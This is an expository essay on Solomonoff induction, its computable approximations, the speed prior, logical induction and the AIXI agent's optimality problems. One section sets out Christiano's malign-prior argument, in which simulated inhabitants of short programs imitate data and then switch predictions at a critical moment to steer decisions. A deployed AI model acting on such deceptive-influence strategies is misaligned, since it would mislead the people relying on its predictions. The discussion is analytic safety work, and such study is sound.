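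The best defence compares ways of assigning weights. Suppose a program lists the hypotheses and a forecaster gives hypothesis number $i$ the weight $1/(i(i+1))$. These weights add up to 1, but hypothesis number $2^{1000}$ gets about $2^{-2000}$. With the weights $2^{-K(i)}$ it gets about $2^{-20}$, up to a constant factor, because "two to the power of a thousand" is a short description. If this hypothesis is a good predictor, the bound on the forecaster's regret falls from about 2,000 bits to about 20 plus a constant.

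The weights $2^{-K(i)}$ can't be improved in this way, because they give every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other lower semicomputable weighting gives it. Preferring short programs is therefore a good hedge for someone who doesn't know which weighting would be best. This partly answers Sterkenburg's objection, since it gives program length a role that an arbitrary positive weighting wouldn't have. But the justification is again dominance, this time over other weightings, and dominance gives no reason to think that the true hypothesis is simple. The fixed fraction also depends on the choice of universal machine.

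A Solomonoff predictor learns quickly only if the source of its data has a short program on the predictor's universal machine. The compact laws of known physics suggest that many sources have short programs on ordinary machines, which is a reason to expect the method to work well in our world. However, this argument is circular in the way Hume described, because it uses induction to justify induction.

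### Short programs with inhabitants

In *Better priors as a safety problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the choice of prior matters for AI safety. He writes that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people don't endorse. He has also argued that some short programs in the Solomonoff prior describe worlds whose inhabitants would try to influence predictions made with it.

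The prior depends on a program's length but not its running time. A short program can therefore simulate a whole world for an enormous time and print a record from some place inside it. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, yet it can imitate a universal machine.

The argument assumes that intelligent beings with vast computing power eventually arise in some worlds with short programs. It also assumes that some of them realise that reasoners elsewhere rely on the Solomonoff prior, and want to influence those reasoners' decisions. They could work out what data such reasoners are likely to see and reproduce it at the place from which the program takes its output. At a critical moment they would switch to output that served their aims. The argument also requires these programs to have enough weight to compete with the intended one,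 which describes our world and where the data come from.

The last assumption can hold even though the rival's world contains scheming inhabitants, because they add nothing to the length of the program if they arise from that world's laws. Suppose, for illustration, that the intended program needs 300 bits for our laws of physics and 400 bits to locate the sensor that records the data. The rival might need 200 bits for simpler laws, 50 bits for a conspicuous output location, and 100 bits to select one of the data streams that the inhabitants imitate. It would then be 350 bits shorter and have $2^{350}$ times the weight. Most of the saving arises because the intended program has to pick out one sensor in a whole universe, whereas the inhabitants imitate only streams on which important decisions depend. Nobody knows the real lengths, and other numbers could reverse the result.

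The regret bound limits the damage, because a program that prints a wrong bit loses all its weight. With an advantage of $2^{350}$, the rival programs can cause at most about 350 bits of extra loss relative to the intended program. But they could cause all of it in a single prediction, so the bound offers little protection to someone who uses that prediction to make an irreversible decision.

A different universal machine might help by giving our physics a very short code. The intended program would then no longer need most of its 300 bits for the laws, but it would still need the 400 bits that locate the sensor. The inhabitants would also have to guess which machine the reasoners use, and groups with different aims might cancel out each other's influence.

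The assumption about motives is also open to doubt. No program can run the Solomonoff predictor, so the inhabitants would have a reason to interfere only if somebody relied on a close enough approximation. An approximation that limits running time would exclude programs that have to simulate a world for billions of years before they print anything. This protects people who use such approximations, but the ideal predictor still includes those programs, because its mixture contains every program by definition.

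One could also accept the conclusion. If the rival programs had most of the weight, someone whose degrees of belief matched the Solomonoff prior should, by their own standards, conclude that they are probably living in one of the imitations and that the strange predictions are correct. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that a program's length measures how probable a world is.

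## What computable approximations keep of the ideal

The Solomonoff predictor cannot be computed, so anyone applying the theory has to run something else. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability, his name for the prior, could still serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, real methods improve by getting closer to the ideal predictor.

Sterkenburg compares this claim to ideal epistemology, which asks what rationality would demand of a reasoner with no cognitive limits. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2021), defends such norms even though no human can satisfy them, partly because humans can approximate them. For instance, nobody's beliefs are all consistent, but a person who notices a contradiction usually has a reason to remove it. The comparison supports treating Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal only if getting closer to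 it also leads to better predictions.

### Capping length and running time

The usual approximation limits how long a program may be and how many steps it may take. For a maximum length of $L$ bits and a maximum of $T$ steps, define

$$M_{L,T}(x)=\sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for $x$ that have at most $L$ bits and print $x$ within $T$ steps. A computer can calculate this sum exactly, and the sum rises to the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ as both limits grow. The cost also grows quickly. There are about 2.2 trillion bit strings of up to 40 bits, and running each for a million steps would take about 70 years at a billion steps per second. Every ten extra bits multiply the time by about 1,000.

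The capped version keeps the regret bound for programs within the limits. If a 35-bit program prints the data in time, the predictor's total loss is at most 35 bits. But if the shortest program that prints the data has 41 bits and $L$ is 40, the bound doesn't apply, and the predictor might do no better than coin tossing on a million bits, while the ideal predictor would lose at most 41 bits.

Random data are also a problem, because a record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program of 40 bits or fewer. The capped sum is then zero, and the predictor needs a default. Solomonoff avoids this by searching over models that assign probabilities. If a model's program has $|R|$ bits and the model gives the data probability $S$, its weight is $2^{-|R|}S$, so the models with the most weight have the lowest score $|R|-\log_2 S$. For example, a 50-bit model with $-\log_2 S = 900$ scores 950.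 A 200-bit model with $-\log_2 S = 700$ scores 900, so it has $2^{50}$ times as much weight.

The forecaster then predicts with the heaviest set of models that a search can find in the time available. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, notes that one can't know whether any particular model has the maximum weight. He adds in a 2009 chapter that no finite search gives a useful upper limit on the approximation's error. A longer search can make the next prediction worse if it finds a short program that fits the data so far but gets the next bit wrong.

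Solomonoff thinks this hardly matters in practice. Forecasters need to know how well their approximation will predict new data, and they can estimate that by testing it on data they have held back. The advice is sensible, but the test works for any prediction method, so it doesn't support using Solomonoff's prior as the standard. The test also assumes that new data will resemble the held-back data.

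He also argues that a long enough search will eventually reduce the error as far as possible, but no computable method can guarantee this. The estimates of any single prediction converge to the ideal value, but Putnam's construction still applies to a forecaster who lets a program decide when to stop searching.

### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction are that its prior depends on the choice of universal machine and that the prior is uncomputable. Defenders usually reply that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that these replies don't work together, because the approximations need not converge.

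The convergence reply relies on the theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. Suppose forecaster B gives positive probability to every event that forecaster A does. Then A is certain that their probabilities for all future events will converge as they see the same data. Neth infers from dominance that any two Solomonoff priors, once normalised, meet this condition in both directions.

Computable approximations can fail to meet it. For any computable measure $p$, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence to which $p$ gives probability zero. Another computable measure $q$ can give that sequence positive probability. Neth then applies a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that $q$ must give positive probability to polarisation. Polarisation here means that, as $p$ and $q$ are updated on the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any one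 event grows towards 1, the maximum possible.

For example, suppose forecaster A treats the data as tosses of a fair coin, while forecaster B gives equal weight to a fair coin and to an endless run of zeros. Before seeing any data, B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that no 1 will ever appear, and A thinks there is none. After ten zeros, B's probability has risen to 1024/1025, or about 99.9 per cent, while A's is still zero. More zeros widen the gap.

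The same thing can happen with capped approximations. Suppose two forecasters use different machines, each with a cap of 40 bits, and the data follow a pattern that needs 38 bits on the first machine and 45 on the second. The first forecaster learns the pattern, but the second may never learn it. A higher cap would let the second learn this pattern, but might also let it learn others that the first can't. Using the same machine doesn't guarantee agreement either, because the forecasters could choose different time limits.

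One could require everyone to use the same list of hypotheses, since forecasters who share a list but weight it differently do converge if one of the hypotheses is true. Neth replies that any such list must exclude some computable sequences in advance, whereas Solomonoff's prior was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability. The exclusion might be harmless in practice if the list covered every pattern that a physical device could produce at a reasonable speed. But that would be a further assumption about the source of the data and would need to be justified.

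Neth also considers someone who says that their real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. He doubts that this is possible, since a physical agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior. Approximating the Solomonoff prior also differs from ordinary calculation, because nobody can calculate a limit on the error. A person who uses 3.14 for π knows that the error is less than 0.002 and can reduce it whenever necessary.

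The dilemma is a problem only for the claim that the prior is universal or objective. Subjective Bayesians already accept that a prior expresses a person's assumptions, so Neth thinks the dilemma should not trouble them.

### Everything is an approximation of something

Sterkenburg raises the more basic problem that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. For example, a perverse rule could give another 1 the probability $(t-n+1)/(t+2)$ after $n$ ones in $t$ bits, so that the rarer bit so far gets the higher probability. One can design a universal machine that gives this rule a one-bit code and every other hypothesis a code of at least 1,000 bits. If we cap code length at 999 bits, the mixture contains only the perverse rule. As the cap rises, the mixture approaches a genuine Solomonoff prior.

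This undermines the idea that machine learning is progressing towards Solomonoff's ideal. One could describe any methods the field had developed as a stage on the way there. The claim is informative only if we first fix a machine and a way of raising the limits. Sterkenburg thinks that arguments for a particular machine would then be arguments for a particular inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to favour some hypotheses over others.

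Sterkenburg finds the gold standard equally weak as advice. All Solomonoff predictors have the same guarantee of convergence, so the guarantee gives no reason to approximate one rather than another, and every approximation loses it anyway. The remaining advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather researchers thought hard about which biases their methods have and when these are appropriate.

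That seems right about the guarantee, but an ideal can also be a useful source of ideas. Whether it has been useful in machine learning depends on what researchers have done with it.

### Evidence from neural networks

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train neural networks to imitate the Solomonoff predictor. They generated random programs for a universal machine, ran them with limits on time and memory, and trained the networks to predict the programs' output in sequences of 256 symbols. Some of the networks were transformers, like today's large language models but much smaller.

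This strategy is reasonable because, when a randomly chosen program generates each sequence, the Bayesian mixture over those programs has the lowest expected log loss. A network that minimises this loss therefore approximates the mixture without having to list the programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that larger networks predicted better, and that some of what the large networks had learned carried over to other prediction tasks.

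The experiment shows that networks can learn to approximate a capped mixture on typical data from one chosen machine. It can't show that they approach the uncomputable ideal, because programs that exceed the limits contribute only what they print in time to the training data. Solomonoff's theory suggested a source of varied training data, but the experimenters still had to choose the machine and the limits.

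In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) investigated whether ordinary networks already prefer simple hypotheses. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which assign a 0 or a 1 to each possible input. With seven-bit inputs, there are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) possible functions. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function the untrained network computed.

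Sterkenburg reports that a function's probability was roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity as measured by Lempel-Ziv compression. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Since about $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$, the bias toward simple functions gives each level of complexity about the same total probability. With a much weaker bias, complex functions would have almost all the probability because they are more numerous.

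Mingard and colleagues also changed the distribution of the initial parameters to put some networks into a "chaotic" regime, where the bias towards simple functions is weaker. After training, these networks generalised worse when the target function was simple. This is good evidence that the bias helps networks learn structured data.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about Solomonoff induction. Every function with 128 inputs is computable, because a program can contain the whole table of outputs, so the experiment tests only the weighting of hypotheses and not the restriction to computable ones. Sterkenburg objects that calling this bias a stand-in for the universal preference for simplicity explains nothing, since every predictor prefers what is short in some code. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which suggests that the finding doesn't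 depend on one compressor. The finding still doesn't explain why real data should suit this kind of simplicity.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects the Solomonoff prior with singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where different parameter values can produce the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. For instance, if a unit's only outgoing connection has strength zero, the strengths of its incoming connections don't affect the network's predictions.

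A Bayesian who uses such a model averages the probability of the data over all parameter values, weighted by a prior. This average, $Z_n$ for $n$ observations, is called the evidence. Troiani and Murfet construct one machine that turns random bits into data with almost the same probabilities. The machine starts with the whole parameter space and repeatedly picks a smaller cell inside the current one, with a probability that matches the prior. It generates each observation from the parameter values at the centre of the current cell.

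By observation $t$ the cell is small enough that using its centre changes the natural logarithm of the observation's probability by at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$ over an infinite sequence, so the machine's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of $Z_n$. The Solomonoff prior dominates the output distribution of every such machine. The prior's loss therefore exceeds that of the Bayesian average by at most a constant, which includes the length of the model's description.

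For $n$ independent observations that meet certain regularity conditions, the predictor's loss then exceeds that of the best parameter values by at most about $\lambda\log_2 n$ bits, ignoring smaller terms. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" gets stricter. In an ordinary statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so with 100 parameters and a million observations the extra loss is about 1,000 bits. For a singular model with 100 parameters and $\lambda=10$, it would be about 200 bits.

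The theorem requires a computable model, but the best parameter values can be uncomputable. It therefore extends the earlier result for a coin with an uncomputable bias, where $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the source is computable, the older bound is eventually better, since it stays constant while $\lambda\log_2 n$ grows.

This is an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, and Troiani and Murfet report no experiments. It shows that the Solomonoff prior predicts nearly as well as Bayesian learning with any suitable computable model, including a suitable neural network, but not that training a network approximates Solomonoff induction or even Bayesian learning.

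### The speed prior

Instead of approximating an uncomputable ideal, one could define an ideal that takes the cost of computation into account. Jürgen Schmidhuber did this in *The Speed Prior* (2002), by giving programs less weight the longer they take to run. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant with a simple formula:

$$S(x)=\sum_p \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

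where the sum runs over the minimal programs for $x$ and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$.

A program can calculate this sum to any precision. Programs that need more than $T$ steps contribute at most $1/T$ in total, so running every program for $T$ steps leaves an error of at most $1/T$. The Solomonoff prior has no such bound because it ignores running time.

If any $\ell$-bit program prints the data in $t$ steps, a predictor using the speed prior has a total loss of at most $\ell+\log_2 t$ bits, so the bound grows with the program's running time. For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, the bound is about 140 bits for a million bits of data. If the program instead takes $2^n$ steps, the bound is over a million bits and guarantees nothing useful. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant also learns random sources if a program can estimate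 the source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Putnam's construction still works against the speed prior, but the loss bound implies that the sequence it produces takes exponentially long to compute. The predictor loses at least one bit per step on this sequence, so if a program of length $\ell$ prints the first $n$ bits in $t$ steps, $\ell+\log_2 t$ must be at least $n$. The program therefore needs at least $2^{n-\ell}$ steps. The time penalty also reduces the weight of short programs that simulate worlds with scheming inhabitants, since a program that simulates a world for $2^{300}$ steps loses 300 bits of its advantage.

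The speed prior requires a stronger assumption about the world. On the reliability reading, the source must be fast to compute as well as computable, and as far as anyone knows, ordinary computers need exponentially many steps to simulate some quantum systems. The speed prior is also impractical. Filan and colleagues show that their variant can't be computed in polynomial time, and their general upper limit on the number of steps is doubly exponential. An example of such growth is $2^{2^n}$ steps for $n$ bits of data, which is $2^{1024}$ steps for ten bits.

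### Logical induction

Limited reasoners are also uncertain about mathematics. They may know a program's full text but not whether it halts, and they may have to act for a long time without an answer. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs longer.

The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the algorithm sets prices, while a theorem prover gradually adds to the list of proved statements. The traders are programs that choose their trades in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The algorithm guarantees that none of these traders can exploit the market.

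Suppose there is an endless list of theorems that follow an easily recognised pattern but have very long proofs. If their prices stayed at 0.6, a trader could buy shares in them and earn 0.4 on each one when its proof arrived. Since no trader can keep profiting this way, the prices must approach 1. The algorithm therefore learns to assign these theorems probabilities near 1, often long before their proofs arrive.

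It combines all the traders into one, much as Solomonoff's mixture combines predictors, and then searches for prices at which the combined trader can't make a significant profit. Such prices exist because trades must vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in price can't make a trader switch abruptly from buying to selling.

This also explains what happens with statements built in Putnam's way, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 1/2. The algorithm can't predict these correctly, but its prices for them approach 1/2. To profit from the errors, a trader would have to act on which side of 1/2 a price falls, by ever smaller margins, and continuous trades can't do that.

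Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge, and that the limiting probabilities dominate the Solomonoff prior when the statements describe the bits of a sequence. Those limits are uncomputable, but each day's prices are computable, and the guarantee applies to them as well as to their limit. The capped mixtures have no guarantee this strong. However, the guarantee concerns the long run and puts no useful bound on how long the algorithm takes to learn a pattern, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

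### Wang's objection to unlimited resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang rejects the strategy of starting with unlimited resources and adding restrictions later. In *The Assumptions on Knowledge and Resources in Models of Rationality* (2011), he argues that intelligence means doing one's best with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has a fixed processing capacity and must respond to tasks that can arrive at any time, including ones its designer didn't foresee. He thinks minor revisions to a theory that assumes sufficient resources can't produce a theory of such systems.

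Computational limits create problems that the ideal reasoner doesn't have. A system with ten seconds to answer has to decide which evidence to consult, which ideas to pursue and what to forget. The Solomonoff predictor uses all its data and every program, so it gives no guidance on these decisions. A capped version runs whatever fits within its limits, but the theory provides no method for setting those limits or dividing time among several tasks.

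The speed prior partly answers Wang's objection because it includes a definite trade-off between a program's length and its running time. Logical induction goes further by giving a standard for the beliefs a reasoner holds before it has finished thinking. But both algorithms still need enormous resources, and neither provides a way to choose which questions to work on when there isn't time for all of them.

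Wang's approach also needs a way to tell whether a limited system has done its best, and regret can provide one without infinite computation. For any data, the total loss of an equally weighted mixture of 1,000 predictors that a computer can run is at most about 10 bits more than that of the best predictor among them. The same inequality gives the Solomonoff predictor its guarantee, but here it applies to a set of predictors that someone has to choose.

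## What the computability assumption gives AIXI

AIXI loses most of the guarantees that the Solomonoff predictor has when the source is computable. This is because a predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts, while an agent's actions affect what it observes, so the agent may never see the evidence that would correct its mistakes.

### The decision rule

At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The history $h$ lists all the actions and percepts so far, and a policy specifies an action for every possible history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1.

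An environment $\nu$ takes a sequence of actions as input and assigns probabilities to the percepts, written $\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})$. AIXI mixes environments in the way that the Solomonoff prior mixes hypotheses about a sequence:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Conditioning this mixture on the history $h$ gives the probability $\xi(e\mid ha)$ that percept $e$ follows if the agent now takes action $a$. Only percepts shift weight between environments, because no environment assigns probabilities to the agent's actions.

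A discount factor $\gamma_t$ sets how much the reward at step $t$ matters, and the factors must have a finite sum. The highest discounted reward that the agent can expect after history $h$ is then

$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t r+V(hae)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward in percept $e$. AIXI takes an action that attains this maximum. The value after $h$ depends on the values after each longer history $hae$, so the calculation runs through a tree that alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over percepts. The averages use updated probabilities, so AIXI takes into account what it could learn. It will accept a low reward now if it expects the resulting information to pay off later.

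With the common choice $\gamma_t=0.99^t$, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight. One can instead give the agent a finite lifetime by setting the factors to 1 up to some step and 0 afterwards. Hutter describes AIXI as free of adjustable parameters, but someone has to choose the discount factors and the universal machine. (From here on, values are divided by the total remaining weight, so that a reward of 0.3 at every step has a value of 0.3.)

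### Which environments the class contains

The mixture contains every environment whose percepts never depend on later actions and whose probabilities form a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. Using semimeasures allows for interactions that end. The mixture therefore includes every environment whose percept probabilities a program can calculate from the actions, such as a row of slot machines with computable odds, a card game against a computer, or any system with finitely many hidden states and computable probabilities.

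Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, assumes much more about the environment than computability. In a Markov decision process, for example, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Many theorems also assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every situation from every other one, whatever it does. Environments in AIXI's class can have hidden states, depend on everything the agent has done, and contain traps that the agent cannot escape.

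Leike calls it a weak assumption that the true environment belongs to such a large class. Every environment in the class is separate from the agent, though, and the next section covers objections to that separation. Even if the true environment does belong to the class, one wrong action could ruin the agent's prospects forever.

### Forecasts along the agent's own path

One guarantee carries over from prediction to agents. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ is a computable measure and the agent follows some policy $\pi$. Let $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ be the value the mixture $\xi$ predicts for $\pi$ after history $h$, and let $V_\mu^\pi(h)$ be the true value. Leike proves that, with probability 1, the difference between them goes to zero as the history grows.

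In the proof, the policy and the true environment together define one distribution over histories, and the policy and the mixture define another. The policy's action probabilities appear as the same factors in both, so the second distribution dominates the first, meaning that it gives every history at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then implies that the two distributions come to agree about the whole future. A value is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so the values come to agree too.

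The policy's probabilities cancel out of the comparison, so this works even if the policy is uncomputable, as AIXI's is.

The theorem doesn't cover actions that the agent never takes. Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.3 per step, or leave and never return. It considers two environments, a good one with a weight of 0.1 and a bad one with a weight of 0.9. Leaving brings a reward of 1 at every later step in the good environment and 0 in the bad one.

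Leaving is worth $0.1\times1+0.9\times0=0.1$, so the agent stays. Both environments predict the same percepts for an agent that stays, so their weights never change. If the good environment is the true one, the agent forecasts its rewards perfectly, but at every step it gets 0.7 less than it could. A predictor that gave the true environment a weight of 0.1 would lose at most 3.3 bits in total.

### Priors that keep AIXI on a fixed policy

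Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior they call the dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in this way under almost any computable policy. The version in Leike's thesis starts with an ordinary universal mixture, a policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Each environment gets a modified copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior leaves each environment with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old weight and moves the rest to the copy.

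Every environment still has positive weight, so this is a universal prior. While the agent follows $\pi$, no percept can distinguish an environment from its copy, so the originals keep a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight and the copies keep $1-\varepsilon$. Deviating yields at most 1 in the originals and 0 in the copies, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as the value of $\pi$ under the original mixture is above $\varepsilon$. In the example above, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the policy is to stay, but the agent would leave if staying yielded only 0.05.

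This can make AIXI fail at tasks that seem trivial for it. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds here if it maximizes only the next reward. Such an agent would lose almost no reward by deviating at a step where it expects $\pi$ to be wrong.

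Their indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions. The universal machine reads $m$ extra random bits, each of which determines whether it flips one of the agent's actions before passing it to the environment. The environment then effectively receives random actions whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same value.

Limiting how many extra bits one machine needs to imitate another wouldn't exclude dogmatic priors. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the dogmatic machine can imitate the original with only 10 extra bits. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the original needs a number of extra bits roughly equal to the complexity of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which is small for a policy like "do nothing". In prediction, by the invariance theorem, such small constants make only small differences in total loss. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI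 has no counterpart to that theorem.

One can object that both priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural. On an ordinary machine, a program that punishes every deviation from $\pi$ is about as short as one that rewards every deviation, so the threats and promises might roughly cancel. This is only a plausibility argument because, as Müller's failed search showed, there is no agreed definition of a natural machine that would turn it into a theorem.

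### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* contains a similar result for mixtures in prediction. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

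For any policy $\pi$, a rival that does better in some environment must choose a different action from $\pi$ after some history that both can reach. Another environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment. This second environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

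In the earlier example, leaving earns 1 and staying earns 0.3 in the good environment. But the class also contains an environment where staying at the first step earns 1 forever and leaving earns 0. The same argument works for a policy that ignores all its observations. The result therefore holds because the class is so broad that, for any choice, it includes an environment where that choice is the right one.

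### Measuring intelligence with the same mixture

One could compare policies by their average performance instead. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this in 2007 as a definition of machine intelligence, which they described informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter measure of a policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's value in environment $\nu$ at the start. This sum equals the value of $\pi$ in the mixture $\xi$, which AIXI maximises by definition. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score, provided that the measure and the agent use the same machine.

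No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes environments that always give a reward of 0 and others that always give 1. Computable policies can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that copied AIXI's first 459 actions from a table would score within 0.01 of AIXI. But even with only two possible percepts, the table would need about $10^{138}$ entries.

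The ranking depends on the weights. If the example's two environments were the only ones, staying would score 0.3 and leaving 0.1. With equal weights, staying would still score 0.3, but leaving would score 0.5. Changing the relative lengths of two programs by about three bits is enough to reverse the order.

Leike and Hutter prove much more extreme versions. For any $\varepsilon$, there is a machine on which AIXI, built with another machine, scores at most $\varepsilon$ while some other policy scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. This machine gives almost all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. There is also a machine on which doing nothing scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

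The restriction to computable environments matters less than the choice of universal Turing machine. Over any finite number of steps, some computable environment approximates an uncomputable one arbitrarily closely, and discounting makes the later steps negligible. Adding an uncomputable environment to the sum would therefore change the scores about as much as giving more weight to the computable one that approximates it.

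*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats this theory's "Universal AI" as the theoretically well understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The report says that this endpoint gives some formal grounding to its discussion of how AI might develop from human level to superintelligence. It informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

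But an endpoint requires a scale, and each universal machine defines its own, with its own AIXI at the top. The theory defines maximal intelligence relative to a machine, but it doesn't let us show that two systems would rank in the same order on every machine. The growth projections in the introduction to *From AGI to ASI* don't depend on such a ranking, because they extrapolate trends in hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency, which together suggest roughly tenfold growth in effective computing power per year.

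### Exploration and its price

Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on the weights. It concerns the gap between the agent's value and the best value still achievable from its current situation. The strong version requires this gap to go to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve this. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero. Leike and Hutter (2017) called weak asymptotic optimality the only known objective and nontrivial notion of optimality for such general agents.

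Orseau (2010) showed in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI lacks even the weak property. Suppose that pressing a button has never given any reward, while another action reliably gives 0.5. Each press forgoes that 0.5, and discounting limits how much a discovery could be worth, so at some step AIXI presses the button for the last time. Another computable environment is identical through that step, but every later press gives a reward of 1. AIXI sees the same history there, so it never presses the button again and never discovers the reward. This failure can occur without a prior designed to cause it.

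The remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own expected reward justifies. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for a much simpler problem. The agent draws an environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected gap goes to zero if the true environment belongs to the countable class the agent considers.

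In the example, an agent using Thompson sampling draws the good environment with probability 0.1 each time, and leaves when it does. The chance that it has left after 50 draws is $1-0.9^{50}$, about 99.5 per cent. The table compares its reward per step with that of the agent that, like AIXI, maximises expected reward.

| True environment | Maximising expected reward | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
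| Leaving pays 1 | 0.3 forever | 0.3 until it leaves, then 1 forever |
| Leaving pays 0 | 0.3 forever | 0.3 until it leaves, then 0 forever |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in both cases. In the bad environment it eventually earns no reward, but no policy could do better from there, so the gap is zero. Under the agent's initial weights, eventually leaving gives an average long-run reward of 0.1 per step, compared with 0.3 for staying.

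Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores deliberately. It calculates how much information it could expect to gain about which environment it is in. If this exceeds a threshold, it spends a while gathering information. Otherwise, it acts like AIXI for one step. In the example, leaving would yield about 0.47 bits of information. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so BayesExp must eventually leave too. BayesExp seeks information about the environment because an agent that merely sought unpredictable percepts could spend its time watching random noise.

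BayesExp achieves weak asymptotic optimality, but Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, since an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap.

A commenter in the online discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* raised a different objection to forcing an agent to explore during an initial learning period. An agent with a good prior would already explore as much as it should, while for an agent with a bad prior, the learning period might not rule out some environments that could cause disaster later. BayesExp and Thompson sampling avoid the second problem because they never permanently stop exploring, but this also leaves them exposed to traps.

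Stronger guarantees require assumptions about the environment beyond computability. Leike shows that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and the discount factors meet some minor conditions, asymptotic optimality implies that the average reward lost per step, compared with the best policy, goes to zero. In the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward is strongly asymptotically optimal without extra exploration if it becomes more patient over time, as it does with discount factors of $1/t^2$.

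### How uncomputable AIXI is

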